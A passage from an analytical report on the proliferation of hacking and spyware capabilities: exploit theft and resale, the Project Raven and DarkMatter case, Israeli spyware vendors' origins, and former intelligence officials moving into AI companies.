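His contact with the buyer was narrow. He used encrypted messages and a false name, and the broker may never have learned who he was or where he worked. People can pass on useful know-how at a distance, as the laser builders in Collins's study did by telephone. But Operation Zero's staff never worked beside him, and they could not have learned from him how Trenchant chose its targets or ran its teams. The broker was probably paying for a continuing source inside a good exploit company. A former employee could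 have sold the same eight files once, but would have found it harder to promise updates.

### Coruna's three users

The South Korean broker's use of the code shows how quickly a seller loses control of it. Coruna, a toolkit for breaking into iPhones, spread further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three sets of users during 2025. The kit contains 23 exploits and works on iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

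In February 2025 Google captured parts of the kit while a customer of a surveillance company was using it against specific targets. Google doesn't name the customer or the company. Spyware vendors sell mostly to governments, so the customer was probably a government, but Google doesn't say so.

That summer the same code appeared on many compromised Ukrainian websites, including those of local services and online shops. It attacked only selected iPhone users from one area. Google attributes this campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year the kit was on a great many fake Chinese finance sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever their owners were. This third group operated from China and was after money. It had added its own software to search phones for bank details and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

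The spread closely fits the Pall Mall definition of proliferation, because access widened at each step and the last users had no oversight. It also shows that exploits can remain useful to thieves after they stop being useful to spies. Apple had repaired one of the main flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. An exploit that fails on updated software is of little use to an intelligence service that wants one careful diplomat's phone, but a thief can still use it against people who haven't updated.

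Coruna came with extensive notes in native English, which must have made it easier for strangers to use. The files contained some of the know-how that a buyer might otherwise have needed a person to explain. Google warns that several groups have now learned advanced techniques from Coruna and can combine them with newly found flaws. Google also thinks a language model may have written some of the comments in the Chinese group's additions.

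It is less certain who made Coruna. Google does not name a developer and says it is "unclear" how the kit passed from one group to the next, though it suspects an active second-hand market. Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays their account and adds that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold the kit to the Russian government.

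The link between Williams and the Russian spies' use of the kit is an inference. If the former employees are right, a Trenchant product ended up with the spies at a time when Williams, Trenchant's general manager, was selling the company's products to a Russian broker. But prosecutors have identified the stolen tools only as Items 1 to 8 and have never said what they attack. Williams admitted selling to a broker, but the public record does not show which of the eight items, if any, the broker passed to the Russian state. The earliest user that Google found was a surveillance company's customer, and either that customer or the company could have lost or resold the kit without Williams's help.

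### How the Emirates hired a hacking team

In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help it build an equivalent of America's National Security Agency. The State Department licensed CyberPoint to help the UAE collect information from communications systems inside and outside the country, but barred the company from targeting Americans. CyberPoint staffed the work, which became known as Project Raven, with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) sets out what Reuters reported about the case in 2019, alongside the later court papers.

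To outsiders, Raven was an effort to help a friendly state defend itself against terrorism. Nine former members told Reuters that new employees learned in a second briefing that its real purpose was offensive. The most important change was in the targets. The first belonged to the Islamic State group, but the list later included other governments, journalists and human rights activists. The team also began to collect Americans' communications, reportedly including emails from Michelle Obama. Some members objected and helped write rules for handling Americans' data, but the team did not always follow those rules.

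Around the end of 2015 the Emirati government moved the contract from CyberPoint to a local company, DarkMatter. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke were among the managers who moved to DarkMatter. All three had served in the US military, and Baier and Adams had also worked in the intelligence community. In their *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, they admitted that DarkMatter did not have enough experience or expertise to carry out hacking operations until it hired people from CyberPoint.

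DarkMatter offered the managers more money, and they then recruited former colleagues by promising higher pay and a larger budget for operations. The new group worked in the same building as before, using the same terminals and infrastructure. For two months DarkMatter's recruits sat alongside people who still worked for CyberPoint. The new managers kept using CyberPoint's controlled information, although CyberPoint had repeatedly told its staff not to share it. Even open hiring therefore transferred some codified knowledge as well as people.

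The three men contributed largely by making the organisation work. Baier advised DarkMatter's executives and took instructions from an Emirati intelligence agency. Adams directed operations for most of the first year, and Gericke later supervised the development of tools. They interviewed and hired new staff from around the world, and they knew what to buy. In 2016 DarkMatter paid one American company about $750,000 for a phone exploit and another more than $1.3 million for a package that included a second exploit.

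DarkMatter's staff had to build a system around each of the two purchased exploits before they could use it properly. HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M Hacking* recounts that the phone's maker updated its software in September 2016, which made the first system much less useful, so the team created another. A further update in August 2017 limited the second system too. In all, the team carried out thousands of operations with the two systems. A customer with only the bought code would have been left with very little after the first update, but DarkMatter had people who could find a replacement and get it working within months.

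This is the best evidence in either case that know-how moved with people and gave an employer something it had lacked. But although DarkMatter gained a capability, the Emirati government had already been getting much the same service from many of the same people through CyberPoint, for years and with American permission. The move in 2016 removed the American licence and its limits, and the operations then became wider and more sophisticated. Most of the spread to the Emirates had probably happened before anybody broke the export rules.

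It is also unclear how much the Emiratis learned to do themselves. CyberPoint's team had trained staff at the Emirati agency, yet DarkMatter's hacking group consisted of the company's foreign employees and still depended on them after four years. The government may have hired people with hacking skills without acquiring those skills itself. Some of DarkMatter's foreign staff moved on to G42, an Abu Dhabi company that has since become known for AI, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*. DarkMatter's founder told the Associated Press in 2018 that the company did no hacking, though he acknowledged hiring former CIA and NSA analysts.

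### The 2021 settlement

The Justice Department charged the three men with two conspiracies. The first was to break US arms-export law by providing a "defence service" to foreigners without a licence. The second was to commit computer fraud and access-device fraud, which covers the misuse of stolen logins. Under the deferred prosecution agreement of September 2021, the department promised to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to its terms.

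Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1,685,000. Each sum matched the minimum the man had gained from the work after US federal income tax, so the penalties took back their earnings and added little or nothing. The other terms may have hurt them more. They can never again hold an American security clearance or work for the Emirati security services, and for three years they needed the department's approval before taking any job that involved hacking.

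None of the three men went to prison, even though CyberPoint had warned them in writing and in person that they would need a new licence. Van Grack, a former senior national-security official at the Justice Department, and Folio, another former prosecutor, think the project's history made a trial risky. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the men knew they were breaking the law. The men could have replied that they were doing the same work they had done at CyberPoint, where they believed it was legal. Many other Americans had done similar work without being charged, which made it harder to argue that everyone knew the rules and to justify singling out three people.

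That explanation is convincing, and it points to a wider difficulty. Williams's false name and deleted traces show that he knew he was stealing. The Raven managers kept the same desks and did the same job for the same government, but a different company paid them. Van Grack and Folio read the settlement as a warning, and they note that a senior official had described the case as part of an effort to police the transfer of "human knowledge". Congress later restricted the foreign jobs that former intelligence staff may take.

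The CIA was worried about such jobs even before the settlement. Earlier in 2021, its assistant director for counterintelligence wrote to former officers about a "detrimental trend" of foreign governments hiring them to build up their spying, SecurityWeek reported. She asked them to protect the agency's secrets, but those who took such jobs would still bring their skills with them.

### Theft and hiring compared

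Williams's case is weaker evidence about the effects of job changes than it first seems. He moved from an intelligence agency to a contractor that served the same group of governments, a move that states would have little reason to worry about. The thefts began about six years later, and what he took belonged to his employer at the time. His years at the agency gave him a career in the field and perhaps his colleagues' trust, but there is no sign that he sold anything he had learned there. Someone who had never worked for a state could have committed the same crime with the same network account.

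The buyers also differed. Russia already has large hacking services, so eight more exploits probably saved it some time and money without giving it a new kind of ability. Later buyers, such as the South Korean broker's customers, may have gained more, even though they had no dealings with Williams. The Emirates got a working team that served one government. DarkMatter's recruits could work for only a limited number of clients at once, while Williams's files could be copied for any number of buyers.

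Stolen exploits become less useful as people update their phones, although this happened slowly with Coruna. DarkMatter's team showed that skilled staff can keep replacing them. A state that loses files to a rival can warn the software's maker and wait, but a state that loses a team has to persuade its members to stop or make it a crime for them to continue. The United States did neither in the Emirates for four years.

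### Should companies write exploits at all?

The Williams case led some activists to question whether private companies should develop exploits for governments. Trenchant belonged to a large defence contractor, sold only to close allies and kept its code off the internet, but its general manager sold that code to Russia. Uren calls the episode almost as serious as a leak from a Five Eyes agency.

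Even so, Uren argues against ending the private trade, because governments need exploits and can't all make their own. The National Security Agency has the size and the budget for specialist teams. It uses exploits sparingly, since each use risks exposing them, and it won't want to hand them to an agency that might use them on a short criminal inquiry. The FBI needs tools for such inquiries, and may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies have a legitimate need for exploits but too few skilled people to write them. Private firms meet this need, and Uren expects governments to press them for better personnel security while continuing to buy from them.

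The argument about need is strong. Closing the firms would also put a few hundred people with rare skills out of work, and DarkMatter's successors could offer them jobs. Uren concedes that secrets are arguably less likely to leak from an intelligence agency than from a company, and that no security will stop every leak. Governments then have to decide how much risk of occasional disasters they should accept to equip their smaller agencies.

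Better personnel security would have to start with the most senior staff. Trenchant could have required a second person to approve any copying from the secure network and given the leak inquiry to someone who did not report to anyone with full access. Both are ordinary precautions, and either might have exposed Williams years earlier or at least saved the developer's job.

Checks on staff would not have helped in the Emirates, because they would not have changed who was giving the orders. The Raven team hacked the people its customer told it to hack, and did not steal from the customer or deceive it. Uren defends firms that sell to "responsible customers", and in 2009 the UAE seemed to be one. It was an ally in the fight against terrorism, and the State Department had approved the contract.

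## How did intelligence veterans shape the spyware market?

DarkMatter hired a whole hacking team for the Emirates, but most governments that want to read people's phones buy a finished product. At least 80 countries have bought commercial spyware, according to *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Many of the best-known products come from Israel. The companies' histories only partly fit the usual explanation, which is that Israeli military intelligence teaches young conscripts to hack and then sends them back to civilian life.

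### A conscript intelligence service

Israel drafts most of its Jewish citizens at about 18, usually for two to three years. Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, can therefore pick from most of a year's school-leavers, whereas American and British agencies have to choose from applicants. It teaches recruits skills such as intercepting communications and breaking into computers. Some stay on as career soldiers, but many leave in their early twenties.

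A 21-year-old conscript gives up little by leaving an intelligence unit because her service was ending anyway, whereas an experienced officer who resigns from the National Security Agency gives up a salary and a pension. Conscripts on the same team also leave at about the same time, so they can found a company together, and an investor who served in the same unit can ask the founders' old commander about them.

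Former members have turned these contacts into an organisation. The 8200 Alumni Association runs mentoring schemes and hopes to match founders with possible chief executives and technical officers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 Alumni Association uses network to support Israeli start-ups* (August 2026). The association expected more than 1,200 people at its conference the following month, and about half of those registered had more than eight years' professional experience.

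Most of this has nothing to do with spyware. A large bank planned to attend the conference, and the association's chief executive, Yulia Bassan, completed her service and a chemical engineering degree, then spent more than 15 years in the pharmaceutical industry. Service in Unit 8200 is therefore weak evidence that someone can break into a phone, let alone that they would sell that skill to a foreign government.

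### Three vendors and their customers

Niv Karmi, Shalev Hulio, Omri Lavie and Eddy Shalev founded NSO Group in 2010. Karmi had worked in Israeli intelligence, but Hulio and Lavie were start-up founders whose previous company helped phone operators fix customers' handsets remotely. NSO's product, Pegasus, takes over a phone without the owner's permission. To build it, the founders needed people who could find flaws in phones, and Israel's intelligence units had been training such people for years.

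Fourteen of the European Union's 27 members have bought spyware from NSO. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identified ten resellers and brokers that sold NSO's Pegasus to government buyers in Mexico, apparently using misleading contracts that hid both the product and its maker. In 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send the company American technology.

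Paragon Solutions has a closer tie to Unit 8200, because Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of the unit, founded it in 2019 with Idan Nurick, Igor Bogudlov and Liad Avraham. It makes the spyware Graphite and opened an American subsidiary in 2022. Its backers included Battery Ventures, a large Boston venture capital firm. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* reports that the Florida firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon in late 2024, but Graham and colleagues describe the deal only as an investment. The Italian government has used Graphite against human rights defenders, and the spyware was allegedly used to target 90 WhatsApp users in more than two dozen countries.

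Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, put together the Intellexa group in 2018. *Markets matter* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider Intellexa Consortium as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. One of Dilian's own companies, WiSpear, intercepted Wi-Fi signals. Predator, the phone spyware that made Intellexa notorious, came from Cytrox, a company that Rotem Farkash and Abraham Rubinstein had formed in North Macedonia in 2017. Dilian seems to have organised the group more than he developed its spyware. A European Parliament committee later found that the Greek government had helped to export Predator, which a Sudanese militia, the Rapid Support Forces, then abused. The US Treasury sanctioned Dilian in March 2024.

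Schneorson and Dilian left the army as senior officers, so neither fits the story of young conscripts who found a company together. A retired commander knows what intelligence agencies want and has met many of their buyers. Younger veterans are more likely to have done the engineering, but there is very little public information about who wrote the code at any of these companies.

Blue Ocean Technologies is the clearest example of Israel exporting skilled people. Rami Ben Efraim, a retired brigadier general, and Ron Tira, a lieutenant colonel, set up the company in 2015 as part of a deal with an Asian country. The trade newsletter Intelligence Online identified the country as Singapore and reported that Israel's defence ministry had granted two export licences for a team of vulnerability researchers to work on Singapore's cyber tools. The Atlantic Council repeats both claims without confirming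 them. If they are right, Singapore bought much the same expertise as the Emirates did from DarkMatter's recruits, but with the permission of the team's home government.

### How the Atlantic Council counted the market

Researchers need a list of other vendors to judge whether these companies are typical. The Atlantic Council's team began with vendors that Amnesty International, the Carnegie Endowment, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab and various news outlets had already exposed. They searched company registers and commercial databases for each vendor's owners, investors, subsidiaries, suppliers and staff, and required at least two open sources for every entry. The list's 2024 edition covered 1992 to 2023 and included 435 entities (companies or people) in 42 countries. Of these entities, 179 were people.

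The 2025 edition extended the data to 2024 and listed 561 entities in 46 countries.

| Type of entity | 2024 edition | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 179 | 55 |
| Investors | 95 | 34 |
| Vendors | 49 | 4 |
| Subsidiaries | 36 | 7 |
| Holding companies | 32 | 2 |
| Partners, including resellers | 24 | 18 |
| Suppliers | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 435 | 130 |

Adding the new entries to the old total doesn't quite give the new total. Graham and colleagues removed at least one entry, L3Harris, the American owner of Trenchant, because it did not meet their definition of an investor. They also changed some categories and published no new total for individuals, so the sum of 55 and 179 may not be exact.

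The jump from 435 to 561 is also a poor measure of how fast the market grew. Only 43 of the 130 new entries dated from 2024, and the first edition had missed the rest. When the researchers found no sign that a company had closed, they counted it as active. Quadream, an Israeli vendor, announced in 2023 that it was shutting down but remained on Israel's company register. The vendor count is also imprecise because it includes foreign branches. The Russian company Positive Technologies, for example, appears eight times.

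Eight Israeli vendors and the companies and people connected to them made up 43.9% of the first edition's entries, compared with 13.6% for the Italian cluster and 7.8% for the Indian one. Israel's share was much larger in early drafts because journalists and activists had written most about Israeli companies, and it fell as the team searched more widely. The list probably omits vendors whose customers nobody has caught, so Israel's true share could be lower still.

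The founders of vendors and suppliers had been involved in an average of 2.2 companies each. The Atlantic Council calls this serial entrepreneurship and notes that it is common among start-ups generally. It matters more in the spyware market because customers who trust a founder or senior employee may follow that person to the next company.

### From one company to several customers

These histories suggest how skills learned in one country's military can be used to build a phone-hacking service in another. Veterans found or join a company, and some of the staff later leave to start another. If licensing rules restrict a company, it can set up in a different country. Governments that couldn't have built the tool then buy it, often through a reseller.

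There is good evidence that staff left to found new companies. Yair Pecht and Sharon Oknin, both former NSO employees, founded Interionet in 2015. Guy Geva and Nimrod Reznik, also from NSO, founded Quadream in 2016 with Ilan Dabelstein, a former military official. Interionet wrote malware for internet routers, which gave its customers a different way to spy. Quadream sold phone spyware called Reign, so it mostly offered governments a second supplier of something NSO already sold. That still widens access if the first supplier has refused a customer, can't get a licence or charges too much.

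When a spyware vendor closes, its staff can take their expertise to other companies. Variston, a Spanish vendor, had effectively gone out of business by May 2024, and Intelligence Online reported that its specialists in zero-day exploits had regrouped at Paradigm Shift. DarkMatter's exploit work also seems to have continued at another Emirati company, Protect Electronic Systems. That company later turned Variston's spyware into a finished product for brokers and governments.

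It is harder to show that companies move because licensing has tightened. In 2017 Quadream set up a company in Cyprus called InReach. Quadream later told a court that InReach existed only to promote its products in the European Union. *Mythical Beasts*, a brief by Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (March 2026) in the same series, treats InReach as a way round export controls. Both explanations may be true, since an office in Cyprus helps a company both sell to Europe and avoid a stricter regulator. Intellexa's subsidiaries in several EU countries with weak or uneven export controls are better evidence of a company seeking lenient rules.

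Other companies stayed where they were. Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, lost its export licence in 2016 but remained in Italy, where a Swiss-based investor bought it and renamed it Memento Labs in 2019. NSO kept operating after the United States listed it. Candiru, another Israeli vendor, changed its name four times and is now called Saito Tech, but the annual changes between 2016 and 2020 did not alter its corporate structure. The parent of the Indian vendor Appin also changed its name several times, eventually to Sunkissed Organic Farms. Renaming a company is much cheaper than moving it to another country and may be enough to confuse a bank or a journalist.

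Spyware is often sold through intermediaries. In late 2025, Roberts and colleagues held anonymous interviews with people from the trade, including some intermediaries. They distinguish brokers, who usually buy and sell single components such as exploits, from resellers, who repackage a whole product with support and training. Bangladesh forbids direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it got Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa's reseller, Passitora, through Toru Group, a Swiss broker operating out of the British Virgin Islands.

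Resellers also pass on some skill. Those working with Intellexa set up training centres where customers learned to use Predator. An officer trained this way can spy on a list of targets but can't write a replacement when Apple or Google fixes the flaws Predator depends on, so the customer has the capability only as long as the vendor keeps supplying it.

Intermediaries make spyware easier to get but also more expensive. The interviewees put the markup at 10–15% each time an exploit changes hands. At that rate, an exploit that starts at $1 million costs between $1.33 million and $1.52 million after three brokers. A reseller charged Poland's anti-corruption bureau a markup of nearly $1.5 million on Pegasus. Roberts and colleagues conclude that such costs keep the best tools out of reach of smaller states and agencies. That is plausible for the poorest buyers, but Bangladesh paid, and a government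 that can't buy directly is better off paying a markup than going without. The brief acknowledges that the figures are anecdotal.

### Would the market exist without the veterans?

The Atlantic Council's data can show that someone worked at NSO before founding Quadream, but not what she knew, how much of it she had learned in the army, or how long Quadream would have needed without her. The 2024 report mentions founders' military service in too few cases to compare companies founded by veterans with those founded by civilians. That comparison would be the most direct test of the usual explanation, but it would require employment histories that Israeli companies rarely publish.

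Italy and India also suggest that conscription shouldn't get too much credit. Two Italian vendors, RCS Labs (founded in 1992) and Hacking Team (2003), predate NSO (2010). India has no conscription, yet Sumit Gupta left Appin and registered BellTroX in 2013, much as NSO staff left to found Quadream. Skilled people often start a rival company when they see their employer making money, regardless of where they trained.

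Hacking Team's history hints at what trained hackers add to a spyware company. Internal files leaked in 2015 showed that it had fewer exploits than NSO and the British-German vendor Gamma Group, both of which developed at least some of their own. Hacking Team still sold spyware to governments, reportedly including those of Ecuador, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but it relied more on outside suppliers. A company can apparently enter this market without a strong team for finding software flaws, but it will probably have a weaker product or pay more for components. This is only one comparison, and the companies differed in other ways.

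Israel also had money to put into such companies. One person Roberts and colleagues consulted said Israeli researchers and intermediaries can get the funding they need to prove that an unusual hacking product works, while researchers elsewhere concentrate on the few exploits that buyers already want. Americans have funded much of the growth. Graham and colleagues counted 31 American investors in 2024, up from 11 in 2023, while The Record reports 26 for Israel and 12 for Italy. These are numbers of investors, not amounts invested, so a large fund counts the same as a small one.

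Demand for spyware comes from governments. Paulus (2025), in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, worries that the Pall Mall Process could increase that demand by treating some government use of spyware as legitimate. Paulus also points out that a government that uses spyware responsibly today may have different leaders in a few years. Israel, which has the largest known cluster of spyware vendors, endorsed neither the 2024 Pall Mall declaration nor the 2025 code of practice.

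Without Israel's veterans, governments would probably still have bought spyware, but from fewer companies and with less reliable ways to break into the newest phones. The veterans probably mattered most to governments that had money and targets but no hackers. These governments got working tools years before they could have trained people to write them, and some may never have been able to build them on their own.

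### From spyware to AI security

Some of the people who built this market now sell AI. Hulio, NSO's former chief executive, co-founded Dream, which uses AI to help governments defend their networks. *Pegasus creator's Dream targets Latin America's new right* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company is courting governments aligned with Donald Trump. Hulio also urges governments to control their own AI instead of relying on American systems, according to TechRadar's *‘You want to control your own AI’* (Collins, 2026). That advice may be sound, but his company could profit from it.

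Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found that Hulio was still involved in a web of cybersecurity ventures with old colleagues from NSO. Dream also planned to attend the Unit 8200 alumni conference in 2026. Dream, like NSO, sells to governments, so contacts seem to have carried over at least as clearly as technical skill.

In Austria, an AI company may have taken over a spyware vendor's business. The vendor, DSIRF, made a product called SubZero and entered liquidation in 2023. According to the Atlantic Council, DSIRF's subsidiary MLS Machine Learning Solutions is believed to be absorbing the vendor's work. MLS develops machine-learning models, and it is unclear whether any work it has taken over includes spyware.

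Selling network defence doesn't spread intrusion capabilities, and governments that have suffered from spyware have good reason to hire people who understand it. Graham and colleagues created a category called "alumni" for cybersecurity companies that share staff and investors with a spyware vendor but show no public sign of shared business or similar products. Such a company could go back to selling intrusion without hiring anyone new. Researchers would probably learn of the change from a leak, a lawsuit or a victim's phone, judging by how they have learned about this market so far.

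## Who has moved from the security services into AI firms?

Spyware vendors hired people who could break into phones. Frontier AI labs also recruit from military and intelligence agencies, but most of the publicly named recruits sell the labs' models to governments, advise on policy, or help keep foreign spies out. Hardly any seem to build models. This matters for proliferation because a retired general can't pass on the same skills as an agency programmer.

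### Selling to governments and shaping policy

Katrina Mulligan leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships with the US government, and Sasha Baker works on its national-security policy. Both served in the Defense Department under Joe Biden, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Mulligan had also worked at the Justice Department, on Barack Obama's National Security Council and in the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, The Washington Times (2025) reported. People with such careers know how the Pentagon buys things and whose approval a project needs. That knowledge is very useful to a company selling a new product, but it wouldn't help an engineer train a better model.

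Dan Driscoll, who was US Army Secretary for 18 months, is the most senior recent example. He stepped down in September 2026 after reported clashes with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Two months later he joined OpenAI as senior counsellor for national security modernisation (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary*). OpenAI says he will advise on how AI can strengthen national security, with a focus on American allies, and help its teams understand what national security institutions around the world need.

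Driscoll may therefore teach OpenAI's engineers what an army wants, and allied governments how an army might use AI. Several countries could benefit from one adviser, much as the Emirates once did from Richard Clarke. But Driscoll is working openly, with allies of the government he served, which is very different from the "uncontrolled dissemination" in the Pall Mall definition.

Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, relies more on part-time advisers. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a national security advisory council with eleven founding members, including former senators and former leaders from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. One of them, David Cohen, had twice been deputy director of the CIA. The company wants the council to find valuable uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and to deepen the company's partnerships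 with government.

Such advisers can get a company a hearing, but they evidently could not protect Anthropic from the president. Six months after the company announced the council, President Trump ordered an end to its government contracts. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reported that OpenAI reached its own agreement just hours later. OpenAI had well-connected staff too, so the number of former officials each company had hired can hardly explain the difference.

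Anthropic continued to recruit from the Pentagon. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon's think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that James Baker joined in May 2026 as "strategist-in-residence". From 2015 to 2025 he led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. At Anthropic he analyses how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. He can bring an understanding of how governments assess rivals, and perhaps many contacts.

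The labs hire from both parties. Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House on AI from its science office, told Axios in June 2026 that he was heading to OpenAI (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). He called a frontier lab "a new kind of institution" and said he wanted to help shape it. Ball had no role in a security service, so his move offers little evidence about the spread of military skills.

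Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) gives a blunter explanation for the hiring of former intelligence officials, which is that AI companies fear a fall in their stock-market value and see contracts with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies as a lifeline. Former agency chiefs can help to win those contracts and also reassure the administration. This explanation fits the jobs that Driscoll and Mulligan do, but it fits less well with the former intelligence staff who run the labs' own security.

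### Keeping spies out

Paul Nakasone led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, until February 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. When it announced the appointment, OpenAI (2024) stressed the need to protect its model weights and training supercomputers. By December he had joined the board of another AI company, WitnessAI, according to AllSides' *Former NSA chief joins board of second AI company in one year* (2024).

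As a board member, Nakasone probably contributes mainly his knowledge of what a well-funded foreign service can do, which should help the board judge whether OpenAI's defences are good enough. He knows this partly because the NSA does the same things to other countries. He could in principle describe American methods too, but OpenAI has no obvious use for them, and disclosing classified ones would be illegal.

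Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's global head of corporate security, has run the company's day-to-day security since August 2025. He previously spent almost 24 years at the FBI. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

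The Financial Times attributes its account to a person familiar with each company's plans, and Constantin names none of the CIA recruits. A former CIA employee might be an analyst, a software engineer or someone who persuaded foreigners to spy, so outsiders can't tell what skills and knowledge these recruits brought. The "internal risk" jobs are easier to interpret because they call for the skills used to look for traitors.

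AI labs have reason to hire people from the security services. Someone planted a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that states and competitors might pressure its staff. Intelligence agencies have dealt with both problems for decades, while most technology companies have little experience of them.

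### Where Project Maven's leaders went

The leaders of the Pentagon's Project Maven are among the people most likely to have carried state-built AI skills into companies, if such skills have moved at all. The project began in 2017 with a small team that used AI to analyse military imagery. It later grew into a system that combines satellite pictures, sensor data and intelligence reports, and suggests ways for commanders to strike a target. Every branch of the US military now uses it, according to the publisher's description of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

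Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the early project, later took charge of introducing AI at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Compass Points' *Maven* (2026) reports that he is now at TWG Global, another financial company. It also relays a retired Marine's account that Cukor told his staff not to break the law, but to ignore any policy that got in their way. A bank might well pay for someone who can push new technology through a reluctant bureaucracy, but hiring him doesn't give it a way to find targets.

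Joseph Larson is the strongest link between Maven and a frontier lab. He led the project from 2021 to 2022, then ran "algorithmic warfare" at the Pentagon's AI office for two years. There he set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson*. He later worked at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, before joining OpenAI in July 2025. Wash100's *Joseph Larson* describes his job as leading the company's dealings with governments in the United States and abroad.

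The former head of Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, manages OpenAI's government customers. According to his biography published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, he started as a lawyer in antitrust and bankruptcy, then ran AI policy at Palantir and worked at Anduril for the first time before taking charge of Maven. Both companies sell to the military, so it is hard to say how much of what he knows came from the state.

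Larson could still bring OpenAI technical knowledge without writing code. He told government contractors that officials can't use AI tools properly without "meaningful feedback loops" to the people building them, GovConWire reported. Someone who has watched analysts misuse a target-finding system, or stop trusting it after one serious error, knows about failures that a laboratory test would probably miss. If Larson passes that kind of knowledge on to OpenAI's engineers, they can build a more useful military product.

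Cameron Stanley, who has led Maven, returned to government after working on national security at Amazon's cloud-computing business, and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Taps Cameron Stanley to Lead Applied AI* (2026) reports that he also took charge of applied AI for the whole department in February 2026.

None of the three has gone on to build models at a frontier lab. Part of the reason may be that the Maven team did not build most of its technology. Amazon, Microsoft and others supplied the algorithms, and the work greatly helped Palantir to grow. The companies' own staff learned what the military needed while working on the contract, so the companies had no need to hire the colonel afterwards.

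### Other people who ran state AI programmes

Vinh Nguyen is more likely to have deep technical knowledge. The NSA recruited him at 17, and he became the youngest person it had ever promoted to its senior executive ranks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Vinh Nguyen*. As chief data scientist for operations, he was responsible for machine learning in foreign intelligence and cybersecurity, and he later became the agency's first chief responsible AI officer. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vinh X. Nguyen* describes the later job as speeding up the use of AI while keeping it legal and protecting privacy.

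Nguyen probably knows as well as anyone which AI methods work on intercepted communications and which have failed. Intelligence Online lists him as a subject of its November article on AI companies' rush to hire intelligence veterans. But it is unclear whether an AI company has hired him. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, lists him as its senior fellow for AI.

The CIA's first chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, also joined a think tank. After three years bringing AI and other new technology into the agency's operations, he became a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution for 2025–26. Such fellowships often leave time for consulting, so they don't rule out work for a company, but neither man is a confirmed example of a spy agency's AI chief going to an AI lab.

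Paul Christiano's move is better documented. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and later joined the US government to test the most capable models, including for abilities that could threaten national security. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He has rare technical skill, but his government employer is part of the Commerce Department, not a security service, and he had already learned much of his trade at OpenAI.

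### Founders who knew the customer

Former intelligence officers have also started AI companies. *From CIA to CEO, Spies Step Out of the Shadows* (Tarabay, 2026) profiles two former CIA officers, Brian Carbaugh of Andesite and Aaron Brown of Lumbra. Both companies use AI to make sense of scattered data, a problem the founders had faced in the field. Investors at first doubted that people from a large bureaucracy could run a start-up, but the founders raised money and now sell to government and commercial customers.

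Carbaugh and Brown brought knowledge of a problem and a good idea of who would pay to have it solved. That knowledge can be very valuable, since an engineer who has never worked in intelligence might spend a year building something no analyst wants. Sharing it also carries little danger, because a bank that buys software for sorting security alerts doesn't learn how the CIA runs agents.

Helsing, a German company founded in 2021 that makes AI and drones for armed forces, had founders from both government and civilian industry. Gundbert Scherf had advised the German defence ministry and knew the customer. His co-founders, Torsten Reil, who had founded a video-game company, and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning specialist, brought engineering skills from civilian industry.

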